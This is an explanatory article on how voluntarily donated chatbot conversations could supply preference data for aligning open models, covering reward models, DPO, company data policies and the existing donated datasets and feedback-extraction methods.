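# Voluntary data donation as a source of alignment training data

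## What is data donation, and why would open models need it?

In data donation, a person voluntarily chooses to give data about themselves for a stated purpose. People have long given medical records to researchers this way. Chatbot users could donate their conversations and their ratings of the answers to help train better models, above all open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download.

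Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. The chatbot writes a stern page citing the housing code and threatening legal action. She replies that this is far too aggressive, because she gets on well with the landlord and only wants a date for the repair. The chatbot writes three friendly sentences instead, and she thanks it. The text of this exchange is stored in a conversation log, with details such as the time and the name of the model. A reader can see from the log that the second letter suited her better, and why. A developer could use it to train a model that starts with the milder letter or asks about tone before writing. If the tenant chose to give the log to a public project for that purpose, she would be a donor. More often, the log stays with the company that runs the chatbot.

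### From a correction to a better model

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the usual stages of building a chatbot, in order, as data preparation, pre-training, post-training, and evaluation and improvement that continue after release. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The pre-trained model can continue a letter to a landlord in any style such letters come in, but pre-training doesn't favour the style a particular user wants. Alignment training is the part of post-training that shifts the model towards behaviour people want, such as following the request, admitting ignorance and declining to help with serious harm.

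Some of this works by imitation: people write good answers and the model learns to produce similar ones. Writing good answers is slow, though, and most people find it easier to judge a letter than to compose one. So developers also use preference data, meaning records of which of two or more responses a person judged better. The tenant's log contains the makings of one such record, with the friendly letter as the chosen response and the stern letter as the rejected one. She never ranked them side by side. A reader infers her judgement from what she did next, which makes it implicit feedback. A thumbs-up, a vote between two answers or a written comment on a response would be explicit feedback. (Extracting dependable pairs from loose remarks takes methods of its own.)

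One pair covers one letter. To carry the lesson over to other letters, developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a single number, its prediction of how good people would judge that response to be. Nobody can supply the correct numbers directly, since few people could say whether a letter deserves 6.1 or 6.4. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gets round this by tying the scores to choices:

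$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. Suppose the reward model currently gives the friendly letter 2.0 and the stern letter 0.5. The difference is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that a person picks the friendly letter is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. The tenant preferred the friendly letter, so the penalty is small, about 0.20. If she had preferred the stern one, which had a predicted probability of only 0.18, the penalty would have been 1.70, and the training step would have pushed the two scores about four and a half times as hard. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both would not change them, and a score of 2.0 has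 no meaning by itself.

Once the reward model predicts people's choices reasonably well, developers use it to train the chatbot. The chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is an approximation, and optimising hard enough against it produces high-scoring responses that read badly, so developers usually add a constraint that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.

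Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, removes the need for the separate reward model. For each pair, it compares the probability the chatbot gives each response with the probability given by a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this training. It then adjusts the weights to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the reward score with the response's gain in probability over the frozen copy, measured on a logarithmic scale. This appeals to small teams because they don't have to train a second model or keep a reinforcement-learning loop stable, though someone still has to produce the pairs.

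### Other ways to get the judgements

The obvious way is to pay for them. In paid annotation, a company hires people, shows them two responses to the same request and records which one they pick. The company can choose the topics, train the annotators and throw out careless work. But annotators judge on a stranger's behalf. An annotator who reads only the tenant's first request, for example, doesn't know that she likes her landlord.

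Users' own signals, however, can be too noisy to serve as the main reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta had millions of live conversations to draw on but still used trained annotators' preferences as its main reward, because the user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. It kept two of the user signals it tried for selecting training examples: whether the user carried on within ten minutes, and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. Both carry less information than a sentence like the tenant's, which explains what was wrong, so the result is stronger evidence against the usefulness of donated clicks than of donated corrections.

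Companies also collect conversations by default, training on what users type unless they find a setting and switch it off. The resulting logs may be identical to donated ones, but donors choose to share theirs, while users under a default may never have known they had a choice. Scraping, the automatic copying of text from public websites, involves even less of a decision, since the people who wrote the pages were mostly writing for other readers. It yields a lot of text but few judgements, apart from such things as votes on forum answers.

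AI models can also provide feedback. In 2022 Anthropic described an influential version called constitutional AI, in which a language model receives two responses and a written principle, for instance that the less preachy response is better, and picks one. Developers use these picks to train a reward model or in DPO, just as they would a person's. An AI judge costs very little per comparison and can make more comparisons in a night than a team of annotators can in a year. In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a judge, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one, or run the code against tests, and the result is used as the reward.

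These two developments have weakened the old case for gathering human ratings in bulk. A test is better than a volunteer at judging whether a piece of code works. Nie and colleagues distinguish assistants for practical tasks, which can learn from rewards that a program verifies, from social conversation, which has ambiguous and subjective goals.

The boiler letter falls on the human side of that boundary even though it is a practical task. No test or list of principles can establish how stern a letter to this landlord should be, because only the tenant knew the relevant fact until she typed it. The same goes for whether an explanation made sense to the person who asked, or whether a reply to someone in mourning seemed cold. Human judgement is also needed for political and moral questions on which people disagree, and for languages and places that rarely appear in training text. An AI judge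 can guess at all of these, often well, but it learned to guess from earlier human judgements, and new ones are needed to find out where it guesses wrong. How many are needed is an open question, though a few thousand well-chosen corrections might be more useful than millions of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

### What the large companies collect

OpenAI has as much access to AI judges as anyone, but it still pays people for this work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for the company under that code name. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's responses. Part of the aim is to make the chatbot less sycophantic (less given to flattery and agreement) and to stop it from presenting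 itself as human. This involves judging tone and tact, where automatic checks fall short.

Project Lily collects users' prompts by default and pays contractors to supply the judgements. A donated log can likewise be useful without any ratings, because real users' requests are hard to come by and others can judge new responses to them later.

The contractors see no usernames, but above the prompt they sometimes see a summary of what the user has discussed before, which can include roughly where the person lives. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a filter model that removes personal information, and it concedes that the filter makes mistakes. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users pleaded with ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT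 conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did not answer, and that after publication it pointed to a help page. As of December 2026, OpenAI's online help says that authorised staff and outside service providers may access content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

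Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear to train on users' chats by default, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 28 of the companies' privacy policies, sub-policies and help documents. By some estimates, these six companies hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its written policies didn't cover this, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface. The companies generally leave business customers' data out of training, but members of the public have to find the setting to opt out, if there is one. Finding it can take some reading. The researchers had to go through six documents for OpenAI alone.

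Anthropic was the last of the six to train on consumer chats by default. Until late summer 2025, it used them only if the user had opted in. It announced new terms on 28 August, and Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks the terms of online services. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as a choice for users, gives existing users until 8 October to decide, and extends storage from 30 days to five years for those who allow training. The choice appeared in a pop-up, which The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* described as having a prominent black "Accept" button and a small training switch that was already on, so users who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to training.

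The defaults have not changed back since. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, confirms that the company trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. ConductAtlas, another tracker of company terms, quotes Anthropic's policy as allowing training "unless you opt out through your account settings". Under the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company trains its models on chats while a setting called "Keep activity" is on. Human reviewers read some of these chats and suggest better responses. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy. King and colleagues' findings on Amazon, Meta and Microsoft date from May 2025.

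Mireshghallah and Li (2025) pointed out in *Position* that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can hand over the whole conversation for training even if the user has opted out. This is still true of at least two of the companies. When a user rates a response, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* At Google, a user who has turned "Keep activity" off and then sends feedback also sends up to 24 hours of recent chats. Giving a rating is deliberate, so it is closer to donation than failing to opt out is. But a tap is not enough for valid consent, and it is doubtful that users who rate a response mean to give away a day's conversations.

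### What open developers lack

When someone runs an open model on their own computer or through a hosting company, the log stays there. If the tenant had used an open model, its developer would never have learned that the letter was too harsh. This privacy is one reason people choose open models, but it leaves developers without the feedback that a closed service gathers every day.

A company can release open weights and still have plenty of user data. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 and also runs some of the largest messaging services in the world. Nie and colleagues refined Llama 3.1 over 15 generations, partly using conversations on those services. In week-long trials on randomly chosen groups of users, seven of the eight models they deployed after launch raised engagement above the baseline. The best raised its breadth by 8.8% and its depth by 19.4%. Over the project, the rate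 at which the characters followed their instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. These figures reflect the whole process, including the annotators' work, so they don't isolate the contribution of users' conversations, and engagement is a poor measure of answer quality. Developers outside Meta can start from the same model, but they can't download the conversations used to refine it.

The shortage is therefore worst for universities, non-profit laboratories and small companies that have no popular chatbot, especially those that want to publish their training data along with the weights, which most developers of open models do not do. Even if they had a private log, they could not release it without permission. They can buy annotations, within their budgets. They can also use a larger model as the judge, but their own model then inherits its preferences and blind spots, and some providers forbid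 the use of their models' output to build competitors. Donation could give them real requests and corrections from people who had agreed to publication, and volunteers have already supplied the data for a few public collections of this kind. European Union law uses the term "data altruism" for the wider practice of sharing data voluntarily, without reward, for the general interest.

Asking for consent first can cause selection bias, because people who volunteer may differ from the people a model ought to serve. For example, chats donated mostly by programmers would be little help in learning what tenants want. Publishing the data also exposes donors to re-identification, in which someone links a record without names to a particular person. A chat that mentions a boiler, a street and a landlord may be enough to identify a tenant. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one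 person's data can change what a computation reveals. It can reduce what a trained model gives away about any single donor, but it can't protect a chat log that is already public. Dynamic consent lets donors inspect, change and withdraw their permission over time. A project can easily honour a withdrawal while it holds the only copy of the data, but this becomes much harder once many other people have downloaded it.

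## What donated conversation data exists?

Anyone can download several million chatbot conversations, but hardly any were deliberately donated by users. Most are public because the operators of free chatbots published their logs. The best records of ordinary use come from paid participants, and these are the most likely to contain exchanges like the tenant's. Researchers keep them on their own servers, where most model developers can't access them.

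### Conversations that volunteers write

Volunteers for OpenAssistant, a project hosted by the non-profit LAION, wrote both sides of each conversation. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that split the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening request, and another wrote a reply as the assistant, often after looking things up. Others continued as the user, flagged spam and personal information, rated messages on five-point scales, or ranked several replies to the same message from best to worst. Any message could have several replies, so each opening request led to a branching tree of possible conversations.

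The rankings can be used as preference data with little processing. A volunteer's ranking of three replies gives a developer three pairs: best over second, best over worst, and second over worst. Where volunteers disagreed, the organisers merged their rankings with a voting method.

More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, producing 461,292 quality ratings and most of the 161,443 messages, which span 35 languages. Of these messages, 8,576 are machine-written. Only 10,968 of the 66,497 conversation trees are complete, and more than three-quarters of all trees are an opening request without a reply. Volunteers liked starting conversations so much that the organisers had to choose at random which requests to continue. Answering took more effort and earned more points on the site's leaderboards. A small number of very active volunteers wrote a significant share of the messages.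 Spanish is the second most common language, after English, because well-known people in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community publicised the project.

Anyone may train on the data, and the models that Kilcher and colleagues trained on it did better on standard benchmarks than the same models without it. The data is less useful here because volunteers made up the requests. Someone without a broken boiler can easily ask for a letter to a landlord about one, but they have to imagine which letter they would want to send.

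### Free chatbots that publish their logs

WildChat collects real requests by offering free access to a chatbot, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI set up using OpenAI's models. Visitors accept a notice about the collection and sharing of their conversations, then chat as they would on any other site. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) counted 4,743,336 conversations from 2,641,054 users in the WildChat-4.8M version.

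About 95% of these users have only one conversation in WildChat, and the average conversation has only 1.7 turns, a turn being one request and its answer. The tenant's exchange needed at least two turns to show which letter she preferred, so many WildChat conversations are too short to include a correction. The dataset is more useful as a source of real requests, for which a developer can generate new answers. Karnam and colleagues also point out that people may change what they write if they know others will read their chats.

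Chatbot Arena, a site run by the research group LMSYS, also gave people access to many models in exchange for their conversations, according to *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). Its best-known release is LMSYS-Chat-1M, which *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes as one million conversations with more than 25 models. Visitors to the Arena can also vote for the better of two answers, but LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't include those votes.

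These users agreed to share their logs, but calling all of them donors would be an exaggeration. Sharing was a condition of using the free chatbot, and many probably cared more about the chatbot than about the dataset.

### A browser extension

ShareLM, a browser extension by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, lets people donate conversations from chat sites they already use. Suppose the tenant had installed it before writing to her landlord. She would have accepted the terms of use and received a random user number, without creating an account. On a supported chat page, a banner would have shown that the extension was recording, with a button to pause it. The conversation would then have stayed on her own computer for 24 hours, during which she could have reread it, given it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or deleted it. On some sites, she could also have rated each reply as it arrived.

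The extension uploads chats automatically after 24 hours, so donors have to remember to delete any they want to keep private before then. A program on the server removes names, addresses and phone numbers, and the team checks each new version of the dataset before publishing it.

The extension's own contributions are easy to confuse with the much larger ShareLM collection, which contains over 2.3 million conversations, mostly from existing datasets converted to a common format. WildChat and the Chatbot Arena logs, each with about a million conversations at the time, account for most of the total. The collection also includes PRISM, a study of the preferences of people born in 75 countries, and a set of comparisons that Anthropic published.

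### Account histories given to researchers

The free chatbots and the extension record only what people type after they agree, but a downloaded account history goes back to the user's first day. In the European Union, data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and ChatGPT has an export function that produces one.

Karnam and colleagues used this right to build InVivoGPT. Through Prolific, a website for paid studies, they recruited 300 ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Participants received $5 for requesting their archive from OpenAI and uploading the conversations to the researchers' site. They could earn another $1 by adding the file that lists the responses they had rated. An archive can therefore hold years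 of a person's explicit feedback along with the conversations that prompted it. The researchers did not collect the file containing names, email addresses and phone numbers.

InVivoGPT contains 138,231 conversations with 825,672 turns, from December 2022 to January 2026. The researchers compared its donors with a sample of 300 from the 837 WildChat users who met the same activity requirements. The two groups had similar numbers of conversations, but InVivoGPT's averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 2.6 for WildChat's. Longer conversations give users more room to object, explain and try again. InVivoGPT's donors had been active for an average of 714 days, compared with 333 for the WildChat users.

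For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected a larger set of histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a website for small paid jobs. Participants exported their archives, and a script in their browsers removed names and contact details before the upload. The researchers paid each person a fixed sum, which was at least the local minimum hourly wage for the expected length of the task. They received 202,590 conversations, with a median of 60 per person.

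Participants in both studies chose to donate their conversations for research, but because they were paid, neither study fits the European Union's idea of data altruism. Karnam and colleagues do not share InVivoGPT with third parties and will delete it within three years of the end of the project. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella publish labels for each conversation, such as topic and month, and the donor's age, gender and country, but not the text. Academic researchers can apply for part of the text under an agreement that forbids commercial use and redistribution.

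They considered a public release like WildChat's but decided against it. Several years of someone's life events can identify that person even without a name, and the participants had not agreed to publication. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed the histories of 1,057 of these donors and found personal health information in 21% of the conversations. A developer who wanted to train an open model on such histories would have to recruit new donors and ask them from the start for permission to publish.

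### Shared links that others collect

The tenant might have liked the friendly letter enough to send her sister a link to the chat. If her sister posted the link on a forum, a stranger could copy the conversation into a dataset. Neither sister would have donated it, because the tenant meant the chat for her sister and never agreed to its use in training.

ShareGPT, an early source of conversation data, was a browser extension that let people share their ChatGPT conversations with a click. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, it collected over 400,000 conversations, and 90,000 became a public dataset before the site closed the interface for accessing them. In 2023 researchers trained Vicuna, one of the first well-known open chatbots, on ShareGPT conversations without asking the people who had shared them.

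*sharetrawl* collects shared conversations on a larger scale. Its programs search web archives, code repositories and sites such as Reddit and Bluesky for share links, open each link and save the conversation. On 9 September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine services, nearly half from ChatGPT and a third from Grok. Access requires the maintainer's approval. The maintainer warns that people share conversations that are "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". Anyone who wants a conversation removed must first find out that it is in the collection, then ask publicly and supply its link.

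### What developers may train on

| Collection | Size | Dates | Languages, or donors' countries | User ratings | Licence or access | Open to developers for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages | 2023 | 35 languages | Yes, with rankings | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| WildChat-4.8M | 4.7 million conversations | Up to July 2025 | Dozens of languages | No | ODC-BY (credit required) | Yes |
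| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | 2023 | Over 150 languages | No | Its own agreement, which bars redistribution | Yes, under the agreement |
| ShareLM extension | 20 users in June 2026 | From 2024 | Any | Optional | The most permissive terms the chat model allows | Depends on the chat model |
| InVivoGPT | 138,231 conversations | December 2022 to January 2026 | US, Germany, Italy, France, Spain | Optional | Closed, with deletion planned | No |
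| Four-country corpus | 202,590 conversations | December 2022 to February 2026 | India, Nigeria, Brazil, Pakistan | None released | Labels public; academics may apply for some text | No commercial use |
| ShareGPT | 90,000 conversations published | 2022–23 | Several languages | No | Unclear | Developers have done so; permission unclear |
| *sharetrawl* | 244,484 conversations | 2022 to September 2026 | Several languages | No | CC BY-NC 4.0, on request | Non-commercial research only |

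Few datasets that developers can use contain both real requests and users' own ratings. OpenAssistant has many ratings, but its conversations are invented. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain real requests without ratings, so developers have to rely on implicit feedback. InVivoGPT could supply both, but it is closed. The ShareLM extension could also supply both if more people used it.

A "yes" in the last column refers to the dataset's own licence. The chatbot's replies may also be subject to its provider's ban on using them to build competitors.

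### Coding sessions and user reports

In 2026 several projects began asking programmers to donate their sessions with coding agents, programs that write and edit code for a user. Besides the finished code, a session records what the programmer asked for and which attempts they rejected, information that tests of the code can't provide. Since April 2026, programmers have been able to upload session files from Claude Code, Codex and Pi to Hugging Face, a large public store of models and datasets, without converting them first (*Agent Traces on the Hub*, 2026).

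Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* describes a fuller donation procedure. The programmer adds a small tool to the coding agent and runs it after a session. The tool checks that the code is public, removes usernames, file paths and passwords before anything leaves the programmer's computer, and shows what it removed. It sends the rest only after the programmer confirms, and a maintainer reviews the session before it becomes public. The project accepts only work on openly licensed code, which rules out most of what programmers do for an employer. According to _josh_meyer_ in *Donate your Claude Code traces to an open CC-BY-4.0 dataset*, the dataset has a CC BY 4.0 licence, so anyone may train on it if they give credit. CodeSpeak's *Donate AI Coding Sessions* offers a similar upload page, but the sessions go to a company for research on software engineering.

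MonitrLLM, built by Ojewale and colleagues, collects less text than the big collections but more explanation from users. To report a ChatGPT conversation, a user opens a browser extension, describes the exchange, notes what it was for and how it went, pastes the share link and gives a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. The system then fetches the conversation. Users can delete their reports later. In a two-week pilot, 26 students, whose only reward was a raffle for gift cards, submitted 206 reports, 194 of them with a conversation the researchers could still open. The average satisfaction score was 4.19, yet the students didn't get what they wanted in 23.1% of cases, so the score alone would have hidden many of these failures. The percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the students were few and all from one university, but the form records users' own accounts of what they were trying to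 do, which the big collections lack.

The newest public chatbot project gives users control over their data but doesn't ask them to donate it. AI Potluck is building an open chatbot under Current AI, an international partnership that plans to spend $2.5 billion on public AI. The prototype, Alpha Chat, runs on Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities with open training data. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes a button that deletes all of a user's data, but no way to donate a chat. EPFL helped develop Apertus but has no part in managing Alpha Chat's user data, so the developers of an open model may see none of the conversations people have with it through a public chatbot.

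### How many people take part

The ShareLM extension has very few users. Its Chrome Web Store page, Don-Yehiya's *ShareLM*, listed 20 in June 2026 and a last update in August 2024. If each user donated about 460 conversations, the average for InVivoGPT participants, the total would be about 9,200, or 0.4% of the ShareLM collection, though people who have since removed the extension may have added more. Installation doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the ten people Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked to try the extension rated installation 4.8 out of 5 on average.

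Trace Commons had only just started in mid-June 2026, when its Hugging Face page listed two donated sessions. One of the first sessions offered to the project came from work on its own website.

OpenAssistant shows that thousands of people will contribute without pay, but it was widely publicized and ran soon after ChatGPT's release, when few open alternatives existed. Its volunteers also earned points and could see how others ranked their replies. WildChat attracted far more people by offering a free chatbot, and the two studies of account histories paid their participants. ShareLM offers donors little beyond the knowledge that they have helped, but it has also had much less publicity than OpenAssistant, so its failure to spread can't be attributed to the lack of a reward alone.

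Public AI, which offers the public access to Apertus, is trying to let users donate chats from within the chatbot. Chats stay private by default. To donate a chat, a user selects it, picks a licence, states how AI developers may use it and chooses whether to be named. The chat goes into a public dataset after review. In the notes of Public AI's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), participants mention about 2,800 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The donation button was still a demonstration, and students were working on a version for general use.

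## How does a conversation become a training signal?

The tenant wrote three messages in the log: a request, a complaint about the stern letter and thanks for the friendly one. If a developer trained a model to imitate the whole log, the model would learn to write the stern letter as well as the friendly one.

Training a model to imitate a chatbot's replies can make it worse. As a check on their own method, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained the small open model Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbot's side of real conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of the imitated replies came from older, weaker models, and users had complained about many of them. To learn from the tenant's log, a developer has to find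 the feedback in it and work out which letter it concerns.

### Finding the feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' reactions into five categories. A user may repeat or rephrase the request, point out an error and explain how to fix it, point out an error without explaining, ask for clarification, or approve. In her complaint, the tenant pointed out an error and explained how to fix it, and her thanks count as approval. If she had ignored the stern letter and typed a new request for a friendly one, that would have been a rephrasing, which is harder to spot because the message contains no criticism.

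One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. After removing those that were offensive or not in English, 223 remained, and 77 of them contained feedback. Of the 101 instances of feedback, 37 were rephrasings, 24 were requests for clarification and 9 were approvals. Only 18 included both the error and the remedy, as the tenant's complaint did.

The team then used Mixtral, an open model, for this task. It flagged 134 passages in the same conversations, but only 58 matched the researcher's. It did at least distinguish praise from complaints. On the full dataset, it produced 173,859 examples, with about 15 complaints for every approval. Three small models trained on the approved replies beat their earlier versions in roughly seven or eight of every ten comparisons by a human judge. However, the earlier versions had only been pre-trained, so almost any chat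 data would have helped them.

### Predicting the user's reaction

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used reactions like the tenant's to train a reward model, WildReward, without preference pairs. They first used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers read a sample and found that most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

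For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b assigned each reaction to one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement (the user builds on the answer with evident interest) and explicit satisfaction. The tenant's complaint would probably count as error correction, because it points out a requirement the letter missed. Her thanks would count as explicit satisfaction, so her log would yield two labelled replies.

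Positive reactions were so scarce that the researchers looked for more among the neutral ones. When a user approved of an answer, the researchers also counted as positive any neutral message within two turns on nearly the same subject. This enlarged the positive set by 29%, but they checked the assumption on only 20 cases, and it held in 90% of them. They also corrected several hundred labels where users had objected to a justified refusal. Then they discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 instances labeled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

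WildReward receives the conversation so far, the latest request and the chatbot's reply. It doesn't receive the user's reaction, because that is what it has to predict. It estimates three probabilities: that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The training penalty adds up the errors on these three yes-or-no questions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\,\log P(y>k) + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big]$$

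The symbol $\mathbb{1}(y>k)$ is 1 if the label is above $k$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose WildReward gives the stern letter probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The tenant's complaint has label 2, so the correct answers are yes, no and no. The penalties are $-\log 0.9$, $-\log 0.4$ and $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11, 0.92 and 0.11, for a total of 1.13. Most of the total comes from the second question, where WildReward assigned a probability of 0.6 to her being pleased. If she had rejected the letter outright, WildReward would have been wrong on the first question too, and the total would have been 3.32. This loss is ordinal, meaning that it uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

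To get a single score, WildReward adds the three probabilities to 1:

$$R = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6$$

WildReward's score for a reply is the average label it predicts. For example, a 10% chance of label 1, 30% of label 2, 50% of label 3 and 10% of label 4 gives a score of 2.6, which falls between a correction (label 2) and interest (label 3). The score has a meaning by itself, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, which is meaningful only relative to other scores. A developer could therefore set one threshold for all requests and discard every reply that scores below it.

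Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models, some almost nine times its size. The figures below are percentages for the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
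| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward leads on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the reward model has to choose the factually correct answer despite distractions of style and length, and narrowly on PPE's test of correctness. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. That is plausible, since someone who runs code learns things about it that an annotator reading it may miss. But WildReward trails on the other five tests, including PPE's test of agreement with human preferences, where training on users' reactions might be expected to help. Its clearest advantage is in recognising correct answers, which developers can often check by other means.

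WildReward was still good enough to train a chatbot. Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight answers to each of about 20,000 requests, and the answers that WildReward scored highest and lowest became pairs for DPO. The chatbot's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model, ArmoRM, chose the pairs. When the researchers prepared the pairs in advance instead of generating them during training, the average rose only to 58.6. A donation project may therefore want to publish a reward model along with its logs, because a reward model can score answers that didn't exist when the donors were chatting.

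The researchers also built pairs of datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size, the reward model trained on more users did better. So when recruiting donors, a thousand people who give ten conversations each may be worth more than a hundred people who give a hundred each. We can't tell from this test whether more users help because their judgements are more varied or just because their requests are.

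### Rewriting the reply the user disliked

A label of 2 leaves out most of what the tenant typed, including her explanation of what was wrong with the letter, which a model can use to write a better one. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search WildChat for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as gratitude, a request for revision or a complaint about style. For each complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new reply following that summary. In the tenant's case, the summary might be "friendly, short, asks only for a repair date". GPT-4's new letter would be the chosen response and the stern letter the rejected one. The procedure, which produced 20,281 such pairs, does not require the letter she actually approved.

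Meta researchers extended the idea to a user's general preferences. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In one version, the model being trained, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrites the reply to address the user's complaint. A language model also reads the user's earlier messages and lists up to five points about how that person likes to be answered. Such a profile can protect unusual tastes. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual one, so a model trained on everyone's feedback at once would tend to become more formal.

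The profile $p$ goes into the DPO formula alongside the conversation $x$. Training maximises

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the friendly rewritten letter, $y^-$ is the stern original, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its frozen copy. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference in the brackets counts. Suppose the log-probability of the friendly letter has risen by 3 since training began and that of the stern one has fallen by 2. The difference is then 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, and further training pushes it closer to 1. Without $p$, this is ordinary DPO. With $p$ in the prompt, the model can learn to write friendly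 letters for people whose profiles suggest they want them and keep writing stern ones for others.

The other version of RLHI works even when the user doesn't complain. The model writes 64 replies to a request, and Athene-RM-8B, a conventional reward model, scores them using the user's profile. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair. So the tenant's dislike of legal threats could affect a later email to her child's school, even if she never commented on that email.

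Jin and colleagues tested the results on held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as each user, chose between the new reply and ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often o3 chose the new reply, and the scores on two general benchmarks.

| Training | Simulated users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
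| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without a profile | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with a profile | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

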